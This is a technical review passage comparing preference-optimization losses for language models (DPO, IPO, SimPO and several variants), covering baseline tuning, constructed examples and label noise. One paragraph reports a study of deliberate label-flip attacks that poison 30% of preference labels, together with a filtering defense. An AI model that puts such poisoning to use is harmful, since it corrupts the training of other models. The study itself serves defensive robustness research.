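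*Insights into Alignment* (Saeidi, Verma and colleagues, 2024) is an earlier comparison of this kind. It compares DPO, IPO, KTO and CPO on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, reporting one score per method rather than results across β. KTO did best on everything except MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but it scores each response separately, so its lead is not evidence about margin losses. The two margin losses, DPO and IPO, scored 59.88% and 59.87% on MMLU when training started from a supervised fine-tuned model. When training started from the base model, DPO led by 0.7 points.

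All four methods scored highest on MT-Bench when trained on between 1,000 and 10,000 of the 63,000 available pairs. Comparing scores after training on all the pairs would measure each method past its peak and favour the loss function whose score fell most slowly.

### Four claims of improvement

Papers that introduce a method often report that it beats DPO or SimPO by several points. Whether these gains are evidence about margin losses depends on what else the method changes and how thoroughly the baselines were tuned.

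Wu and colleagues replace SimPO's logistic loss with a hinge loss. *Cal-DPO* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) adds a squared term for each response to the DPO loss. *AlphaPO* (Gupta, Tang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the logistic loss but changes how it scores a response. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (Omura, Fujita and Kataoka, 2025) presents H-DPO, which also keeps the logistic loss but changes the weight of the reference policy.

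| Method | Reported gain | Settings searched for the method | Settings searched for the baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RePO | 0.2 to 2.9 points over SimPO, AlpacaEval 2 | 4 cutoffs | 4 values of β, 6 offsets |
| RePO's loss on DPO's margin | 2.1 and 3.4 points over DPO, AlpacaEval 2 | no range listed | 3 values of β |
| Cal-DPO | 13.1 points over DPO, GSM8K | 5 values of β | "thoroughly" tuned, no ranges listed |
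| AlphaPO | 7% to 10% over SimPO in relative terms, AlpacaEval 2 | learning rate, β, offset and α | learning rate, β and offset |
| H-DPO | 2.4 points over DPO, GSM8K | several values of α | β = 0.01 and 0.009 |

### RePO and the hinge

RePO's loss is max(0, γ − M), with M as in SimPO. A pair stops affecting training once M passes the cutoff γ, and there is no β. Wu and colleagues show that this is the limit of SimPO's loss as β grows. With the offset rescaled so that it marks the same cutoff,

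(1/β) · log(1 + exp(β(γ − M))) → max(0, γ − M).

Rescaling β alone can't turn DPO's logistic loss into a hinge, but a logistic loss with an adjustable offset can get arbitrarily close to one. At β = 10, its slope falls from 73% to 27% of its maximum as M rises from γ − 0.1 to γ + 0.1, so the corner is already fairly sharp. The unscaled gradient of SimPO's loss grows in proportion to β, so training with it approaches training with a hinge as β grows only because Adam normalizes the size of each update.

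This is consistent with the experiments, in which SimPO improved as β rose from 1 to 10 and then levelled off at about RePO's performance. But the search range listed for SimPO in the main comparison stops at 8, so it may have missed SimPO's best setting. The size of the search did not favour RePO, because SimPO had more combinations to choose from.

Wu and colleagues give no error estimates for the four AlpacaEval 2 gains. If the standard errors are similar to the 0.8 points that Gorbatovski and colleagues found for their 8B models, each difference has a standard error of about 1.1 points. The gains of 0.2 and 1.2 points could easily be noise, while those of 2.1 and 2.9 are less likely to be.

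Applying the same hinge to DPO's own margin, which uses the reference policy and does not average over tokens, comes closest to changing only the margin loss. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 48.2% to 50.3% for Llama 3 8B and from 70.4% to 73.8% for Gemma 2 9B. On Arena-Hard, the gains were 3.0 and 5.4 points, respectively. This is the best evidence in these four papers that the shape of the loss matters, and the hinge beat the logistic loss on every measure reported.

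However, the search for DPO covered only β = 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that 0.003 worked best on a different 8B Llama model. If the same was true here, the hinge loss may have beaten a DPO model that was regularized too strongly. Sweeping DPO's β down to 0.001, with several seeds for both losses, would test this.

The paper also shows that the rest of a method can matter a lot even when the loss shape stays the same. In the Llama setting, the hinge on DPO's margin reached 50.3%, while the original SLiC, which applies the hinge to raw log-probabilities, reached 33.9%.

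The same tables include IPO, which trails DPO by 4.3 to 7.8 points in three of four settings and leads by 2.0 in the other. The search ranges make these gaps hard to interpret. IPO's coefficient was searched over 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 1. With 90% agreement among annotators, IPO's settling margins would be 40, 4, 0.8 and 0.4, while DPO's would range from 22 to 220 across its three values of β. Three of the four IPO settings therefore restrain the model more than any of the DPO settings. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that IPO's best coefficient on chat data was 0.001, a tenth of the lowest value here. If the code averaged IPO's log-probabilities over tokens, as Hugging Face's library does, the IPO settings would instead generally restrain the model less than the DPO settings.

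Changing the training data could also reverse a ranking. In one Llama setting, DPO scored 49.8% on GSM8K and RePO 66.5%. In a second setting, which used a different reward model to rank the training responses, DPO scored 73.0% and RePO 69.4%.

### Cal-DPO contains a squared margin loss

With s_w and s_l for the two log-ratios that make up the margin, so that ρ = s_w − s_l, the loss of Xiao and colleagues is

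−log σ(ρ) + (s_w − 1/(2β))² + (s_l + 1/(2β))².

They describe the squared terms as a calibration that brings each log-ratio to the scale of the true reward. Writing m for the average of s_w and s_l turns the whole loss into

−log σ(ρ) + ½(ρ − 1/β)² + 2m².

The middle term is a squared margin loss like IPO's, with a target of 1/β. The last term penalizes any shift in the average log-ratio of the two responses, which no function of ρ alone can do. Xiao and colleagues say they typically set β to 0.001. At that value, the squared term has a slope of −1,000 in ρ at the start of training and the logistic term has a slope of −0.5, so the logistic term, which comes from DPO, has almost no effect at that stage.

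Cal-DPO both replaces the margin loss and adds a penalty on m. The penalty probably explains why preferred responses became more likely during training under Cal-DPO but less likely under DPO. Training with the squared term alone at β = 0.001 would show which change raised the benchmark scores. Xiao and colleagues added both squared terms to IPO and SLiC and report that each method improved. But the added terms have their own margin target, so that test doesn't isolate the penalty either.

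Their baselines also differ widely from one another. On GSM8K, the starting model scored 28.1%, DPO 21.8%, IPO 27.1%, SLiC 33.7% and Cal-DPO 34.9%. The printed formula for SLiC is the normalized hinge, so changing only the margin loss recovered 12 of the 13 points by which Cal-DPO beat DPO. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the hinge instead scored 5.9 points below DPO. Without the search ranges or repeated runs, readers cannot tell whether these gaps reflect the shapes of the losses or poorly matched values of β.

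In later tests, Cal-DPO scored 2.4 points above DPO in Li's study but 3.6 points below it on AlpacaEval 2 after Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned both methods on their 8B model. Li counts Cal-DPO among the methods with pathological training because its final loss was between 10 and 45. If β was 0.1, though, the loss would have been 50.7 before any training, so a final loss in that range would mean only that the log-ratios had not reached their targets.

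### AlphaPO and H-DPO change the score

In AlphaPO, the score of a response depends on c, its average negative log-probability per token:

r = β · (1 − exp(αc))/α.

As α approaches zero, r approaches −βc, which is SimPO's score. For other values of α, the gradient on each response's average log-probability has an extra factor of exp(αc). For example, if α = 0.25 and c is 1 for the preferred response and 3 for the rejected one, training pushes the rejected response down about 65% harder than it pushes the preferred one up. Any margin loss applied to SimPO's score pushes the two average log-probabilities equally hard in opposite directions, so AlphaPO's gain is not evidence for or against any margin function.

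AlphaPO's relative gain of 7% to 10% over SimPO is about three points at the SimPO scores that Wu and colleagues report for similar models. AlphaPO includes SimPO as a special case and has one more setting to tune. If the search includes α = 0 with all of SimPO's settings, the best AlphaPO score can't be lower than the best SimPO score on the benchmark used for selection. In a fair test, the settings would therefore be chosen on one set of prompts and the scores reported on another. Gupta and colleagues note that an earlier method, f-DPO, used the same family of scores without averaging over tokens, and that no value of α was found to do better than ordinary DPO. The benefit may therefore depend on length normalization. In Li's untuned runs, AlphaPO scored 3.5 points above SimPO, which is well within the noise, and 8.1 points below DPO.

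H-DPO multiplies the trained model's log-probabilities by αβ and the reference model's by β. With π(y_w) and π(y_l) short for the probabilities of the two responses, its loss is

−log σ(αβ · log[π(y_w)/π(y_l)] − β · log[π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)]).

Factoring out αβ shows that this is ordinary DPO with coefficient αβ and a different reference, in which each response's probability is proportional to π_ref^(1/α). When α is below 1, the new reference is sharper, meaning it puts more probability on responses the old one already favoured. The logistic function does not change.

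Omura and colleagues checked whether tuning β could explain their gain. Their main H-DPO setting had α = 0.9 and β = 0.01, so they also trained ordinary DPO at β = 0.009, which equals αβ. All runs started from the same Mistral-based 7B model and used three seeds. The figures after ± are standard errors.

| Loss | GSM8K | HumanEval (coding) | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO, β = 0.01 | 26.4 ± 1.8 | 28.8 ± 0.5 | 31.8 ± 0.2 | 59.6 ± 0.7 |
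| DPO, β = 0.009 | 25.1 ± 1.2 | 26.4 ± 1.3 | 31.9 ± 0.1 | 59.5 ± 0.4 |
| H-DPO, α = 0.9, β = 0.01 | 28.8 ± 2.3 | 29.6 ± 0.5 | 32.3 ± 0.2 | 60.9 ± 0.5 |

The choice of 0.009 was sensible because it removes the sharper reference and leaves the rest of the loss unchanged. H-DPO scored higher on all four benchmarks, which is some evidence that the smaller coefficient on the trained model's log-probabilities does not produce the gain by itself.

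Testing DPO at β = 0.009 gives only weak evidence that no value of β could match H-DPO. Lowering β from 0.01 to 0.009 raises the margin at which DPO settles by only 11%, whereas useful sweeps of β cover a factor of ten or more. For a Mistral 7B model trained on the same preference data, Gorbatovski and colleagues found that the best β was 0.005. H-DPO's gains are also small compared with the noise. On GSM8K, its lead over DPO at β = 0.01 is 2.4 points, with a standard error of about 2.9. On HumanEval, lowering β to 0.009 reduced DPO's score by 2.4 points, more than H-DPO gained.

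In a second experiment, with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, H-DPO at α = 0.9 gained about one point on IFEval but lost about two on HumanEval, where ordinary DPO had scored only 2.7%. Running DPO on the original 7B model at β = 0.003, 0.005, 0.02 and 0.03, with more than three seeds each, would show whether tuning β alone can close the gap.

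## Constructed cases: unanimous labels, wrong labels and missing responses

Benchmark scores depend on the data, the optimizer and the judge as well as the loss. On an invented problem with two or three possible responses, we can calculate each loss's optimum by hand and check whether changing β or stopping earlier would remove a difference between the losses.

### Three responses in a fixed order

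Azar and colleagues constructed the standard example against DPO. A prompt has three possible responses, each with probability one third under the reference policy. The data contain three labels: 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, and 1 beats 3. The policy has one free parameter per response, so limited capacity cannot explain the results. After 18,000 Adam steps, DPO always chose response 1, however strong the regularization, while IPO stayed near the reference when regularization was strong. Tang and colleagues repeated the experiment with all six losses at β = 1. The logistic, exponential and Savage losses converged to response 1, and the other three did not.

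By symmetry, the margins of 1 over 2 and of 2 over 3 are equal. If each is ρ, the margin of 1 over 3 is 2ρ, and the total loss is

2f(βρ) + f(2βρ).

If f never stops falling, a larger ρ always lowers this sum, so no β gives a finite optimum. With the squared loss, the sum is lowest at βρ = 2/3. With the hinge and truncated quadratic losses, it reaches zero at βρ = 1 and stays zero for larger values. The last three columns give the probability of response 1 at the end point.

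| Loss | βρ at the end | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squared | 2/3 | 36% | 56% | 99.9% |
| Hinge, truncated quadratic | 1 | 37% | 67% | over 99.99% |
| Logistic, exponential, Savage | no limit | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At β = 0.1, a common setting for language models, policies trained with any of the six losses choose response 1 almost every time. In this example, the losses produce noticeably different policies only at much larger values of β. The hinge and truncated quadratic losses also protect less against this collapse than the squared loss does, because a policy that always chooses response 1 has zero loss under both. They stop a run that starts at the reference policy, but they don't pull it back if it overshoots.

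The same thing happens with a single pair on which everyone agrees. The logistic loss's optimal βρ is infinite, so ρ is infinite for every β. Under IPO, the winner beats a random draw from the two with probability 3/4, and the loser does so with probability 1/4. The winner's optimal probability is then σ(1/(2τ)), where τ is IPO's coefficient. This is 62% at τ = 1 and 51% at τ = 10.

Labels can be unanimous even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer one response, three annotators will all give the same label 52% of the time. Azar and colleagues argue that this affects RLHF less because its reward model underfits such labels and keeps rewards finite.

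Another reported example has four responses. Response 4 beats each of the others in 75% of comparisons. Response 1 beats response 2 in 99% of comparisons but usually loses to 3 and 4. At τ = 0.1, IPO preferred response 4 and DPO preferred response 1. But when the data compare every pair equally often, the optimum of DPO's logistic loss also favours response 4, because it ranks responses by their total share of wins, which is 2.25 out of 3 for response 4 and 1.49 for response 1. The reported difference therefore probably comes from uneven sampling or incomplete training, not from a difference between the optima at every β, which tuning could not remove.

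### What early stopping and disagreement change

DPO's infinite optimum matters only if training gets close to it. Suppose gradient descent acts directly on the margin of one unanimous pair, and let t be the number of steps times the learning rate. For small steps, the logistic loss gives

βρ + exp(βρ) = 1 + β²t.

At t = 1,000, the margin is 21.8 for β = 0.1, 6.9 for β = 1 and 1.15 for β = 10. The corresponding odds, starting from even, are about 3 billion to 1, 1,000 to 1 and 3 to 1. So a larger β strongly limits drift in a finite run, although β has no effect on the optimum. Doubling the margin at β = 10 would take about 100,000 times as long. Adam increases the margin faster because it enlarges small gradients, which helps explain why DPO reached the extreme in the three-response runs.

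A little disagreement has a similar effect. If 10% of the labels on each of the three pairs are reversed, the optimal βρ under the logistic loss falls from infinity to 1.63. At β = 10, the probability of response 1 then drops from 100% to 39%, compared with 35% under the squared loss. Raising the logistic β from 10 to about 31 then gives exactly the squared-loss policy.

Tang and colleagues reply to the example that real preferences are almost never unanimous, and that losses that keep falling as the margin grows behave reasonably well in practice. Where each pair has only one label, this reply depends on the network treating similar pairs alike. With truly unanimous labels, changing β can't make the losses' optima match, but choosing β and the stopping step together can keep DPO at a moderate margin.

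A loss with a finite optimum can still require early stopping. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested six settings each for DPO, IPO and a hinge loss with an added supervised-style term. In the 7-billion-parameter runs on UltraFeedback, very large likelihood gaps between preferred and rejected responses were associated with worse output, especially for DPO and IPO after 1,000 steps, about halfway through the epoch.

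### The pull of a wrong label

A wrong label matters most when the model confidently ranks the pair the other way, because βρ is then strongly negative. The next table gives the slope of each loss at such points as a multiple of its slope at zero. The last column gives how many correctly ranked pairs at βρ = 0.5 have slopes that add up to that of one mislabelled pair at βρ = −5.

| Loss | Pull at βρ = −2 | Pull at βρ = −5 | Correct pairs needed |
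| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared, truncated quadratic | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Exponential | 7.4 | 148 | 245 |
| Savage | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

Under the exponential loss, a single wrong label can dominate a batch if the model strongly disagrees with it. The Savage loss gives such a label little weight, but it would give equally little weight to a correct label on a pair that the model had badly wrong.

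How far β can compensate for wrong labels depends on which labels are wrong. Suppose random errors reverse a share ε of the labels. Under the squared loss, the optimal value of βρ shrinks from 2p − 1 to (1 − 2ε)(2p − 1) on every pair, so multiplying β by 1 − 2ε restores the original margins. With 30% of labels reversed, β = 0.04 has the same optimum as β = 0.1 on clean labels. The hinge loss needs no correction, because random error rates below 50% don't change which response has the majority of labels. Under the logistic loss, a 30% error rate shrinks the margin 5.5-fold on a pair with 99% agreement and 2.5-fold on one with 60%, so no single change in β restores both. These calculations average over many labels, and a network that memorizes individual mistakes can behave differently.

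Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, prove a related result for reward models. If f(u) + f(−u) is constant, random label errors don't change which of two reward functions has the lower average loss. A straight line has this property, and all six losses are nearly straight close to zero. With a small β and a short run, all six should therefore be fairly resistant to random errors, and the choice between them should matter less. Farther from zero, the Savage loss comes closest to meeting the condition, because its sum stays between 0.5 and 1 while the other five sums grow without limit.

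Nishimori and colleagues report that losses meeting the condition were robust both for reward models trained with synthetic comparisons of handwritten digits and for language models trained with noisy preferences.

### Experiments with reversed labels

In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) ran simulations in which each margin was a weighted sum of a response pair's features, and the aim was to recover the true weights. Changing β multiplies all the weights by the same factor, so it can correct their overall size but not their direction.

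With 10% to 40% of labels reversed at random, DPO's logistic loss had a relative error of 0.63, compared with 0.38 for RW-DPO, the method that Luo and colleagues propose. Their errors in direction were almost equal, at 0.383 and 0.378 radians, and rescaling DPO's weights alone could have reduced its relative error to about 0.37. A better β could therefore have given DPO almost all of RW-DPO's improvement.

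The result was different when only clear-cut pairs, with true margins of at least 3.5, had reversed labels. DPO's error in direction was 0.150, against 0.078 with correct labels. A noise-aware likelihood reduced it to 0.093, closing about four fifths of the gap, and RW-DPO reached 0.092. This likelihood is itself a margin loss,

f(u) = −log(ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(u)),

where ε is the assumed error rate. Its slope, like that of the Savage loss, vanishes when the model confidently contradicts a label. Luo and colleagues tuned every method on clean validation data, so this is good evidence that the shape of the loss can matter after tuning, though only for a linear model with an unusual pattern of mistakes.

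They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs, with three seeds at each error rate. A reward model compared the trained model's responses to 2,000 prompts with those of a model trained with DPO on the original labels. Of the methods in the table, cDPO smooths the labels using the true error rate, while PLC-DPO mixes each pair's loss with the loss for the reversed label, depending on the margin.

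| Method | No reversals | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO | not run | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Reversing labels hardly hurt PLC-DPO or RW-DPO. Finding the reversed labels can't fully explain this, because PLC-DPO's corrections fell on reversed pairs no more often than chance, and RW-DPO flagged only about 30% of them, along with 11% to 13% of the correctly labelled pairs. Both methods also beat DPO when Luo and colleagues reversed no labels. cDPO's smoothing gives the logistic loss a finite optimum even on unanimous labels, but here it made the model worse.

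Every run used β = 0.01, and every method builds on the logistic loss. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of DPO's decline a different β would have prevented, or how the squared and hinge losses would have performed.

Deliberate attacks harm DPO more than random labeling mistakes do. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) reversed 30% of the labels in a dataset of 160,000 pairs, chosen for their impact, and trained small models on fixed text features. The KL divergence from a model trained on clean data was 0.155 for DPO and 0.018 for a version that discards suspect pairs. Under a different attack, with both methods also penalized for moving away from the starting parameters, the divergences were 0.130 and 0.118. Stronger regularization may have narrowed the gap, but the attack also changed. The paper again tested only one value of β,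 1, and did not compare margin losses.

In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) compared DPO, IPO and SLiC by training Llama 3.1 8B on statements expressing or rejecting a particular trait. They reversed varying shares of the labels and averaged test accuracy over ten runs. They also prove that on well-separated data with enough samples, the error in ranking new pairs stays close to zero until nearly half the labels are reversed.

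The proof covers the early part of training and applies to all three losses. Its guarantee lasts for a time inversely proportional to β²D, where D bounds the loss function's curvature. D is 1/4 for DPO's logistic loss and 2 for IPO's squared loss, so the guarantee lasts eight times as long for DPO at equal β. Dividing IPO's β by about 2.8 removes this difference. IPO can still work after the guarantee ends. Earlier experiments also found that accuracy in ranking pairs is a poor guide to the quality of generated responses.

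A sweep of β for each loss at each error rate, scored on generated responses, still seems to be missing.

### Responses that never appear in the data

Rafailov and colleagues describe a problem that no choice of f can solve. A prompt has three possible responses, and the reference again gives each a probability of one third. The data contain two contradictory labels, 1 over 2 and 2 over 1, and no comparison involves response 3. If ρ is the margin of 1 over 2, the loss is

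f(βρ) + f(−βρ).

Under five of the six losses, this sum is lowest only at ρ = 0, where responses 1 and 2 have equal probabilities. Under the hinge loss, it is lowest everywhere from ρ = −1/β to 1/β, so even more policies are optimal. As with the penalty on the training pairs, the probability of response 3 does not appear in the loss. A policy can give response 3 a probability of 0.2% or 99.8% and still be optimal, as long as responses 1 and 2 share the rest equally. Changing β doesn't change this, since it only multiplies a margin of zero.

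The general proof, which Rafailov and colleagues adapted from earlier work, treats the log-ratios of all responses as one vector. The loss depends only on differences between the entries for compared responses, which means many changes to the vector don't change the loss. Lowering the probabilities of the compared responses frees probability for unseen ones, so infinitely many policies minimize the loss.

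Rafailov and colleagues use contradictory labels to satisfy one of the proof's conditions, but the problem also occurs without such labels. Dividing the probabilities of all compared responses by the same number never changes a margin. If the only label prefers response 1 to response 2, and the loss is squared with β = 1, the probabilities 0.73, 0.27 and almost 0 are optimal, and so are 0.0073, 0.0027 and 0.99. For IPO, Azar and colleagues prove that the optimum is unique if the data cover every response the reference model can produce, and their appendix gives an example with infinitely many optima when one response is missing.

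Their main text nevertheless reports an experiment on missing data in which DPO drove the third response's probability to zero at every τ and IPO did not. The dataset they print is the same pair of contradictory labels, which can't produce that result when each response has its own free parameter. The third parameter gets no gradient, and the gradients on the other two cancel at their starting values. They probably meant to print 1 over 2 and 2 over 3, which matches their description. In that case the third response loses its only comparison, and the example is another case of unanimous labels.

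The two-label example proves that bad optima exist, but by the same reasoning, full-batch training that starts at the reference would leave the model there. A language model shares its parameters across responses, so an update that separates two of them can also change the probabilities of many others.

### One preference in a small tree

To see where the probability goes, Rafailov and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network on a toy version of text generation. The network makes three choices in a row, each among three options, which gives 27 paths. They first fine-tuned it on three of these paths, then trained it on a single preference between two of those three, using DPO, IPO or SLiC at β = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

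All three losses moved a large share of the probability to paths outside the preference data, often concentrating it on a few of them. The preferred and rejected paths could both lose most of their probability. DPO sometimes kept much of the probability on the preferred path, but its results varied greatly between repeat runs, as did those of the other two losses. The trends were similar at all three values of β. With so much noise and only one preference, the experiment can't rank the losses.

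IPO's finite target gave no reliable protection here because a model can reach any margin while making both paths less likely. At β = 0.5, for example, lowering the preferred path's log-probability by 3 and the other path's by 5 reaches the target margin of 2 but leaves the preferred path with 5% of its original probability.

Neither β nor the margin function can therefore make the optimum preserve the probabilities that the reference model assigns to unseen responses. A larger β reduces the change required during training, and stopping early limits how far these probabilities can move, but both also limit useful learning. Controlling the probabilities directly requires an addition to the margin loss, such as a supervised term on the preferred response or new responses sampled from the current model.

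Shifting some probability towards other responses is useful. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that slightly lower probabilities for preferred responses tended to go with more varied output and better results on new prompts. It also identifies two signs that the shift has gone too far. The total probability of the ten most likely next tokens falls, or the entropy (evenness) of the probabilities among those ten falls, particularly after rising. Both signs were reliable under different forms of regularization in the study, so a developer could use them to decide when to stop training with any of these losses.
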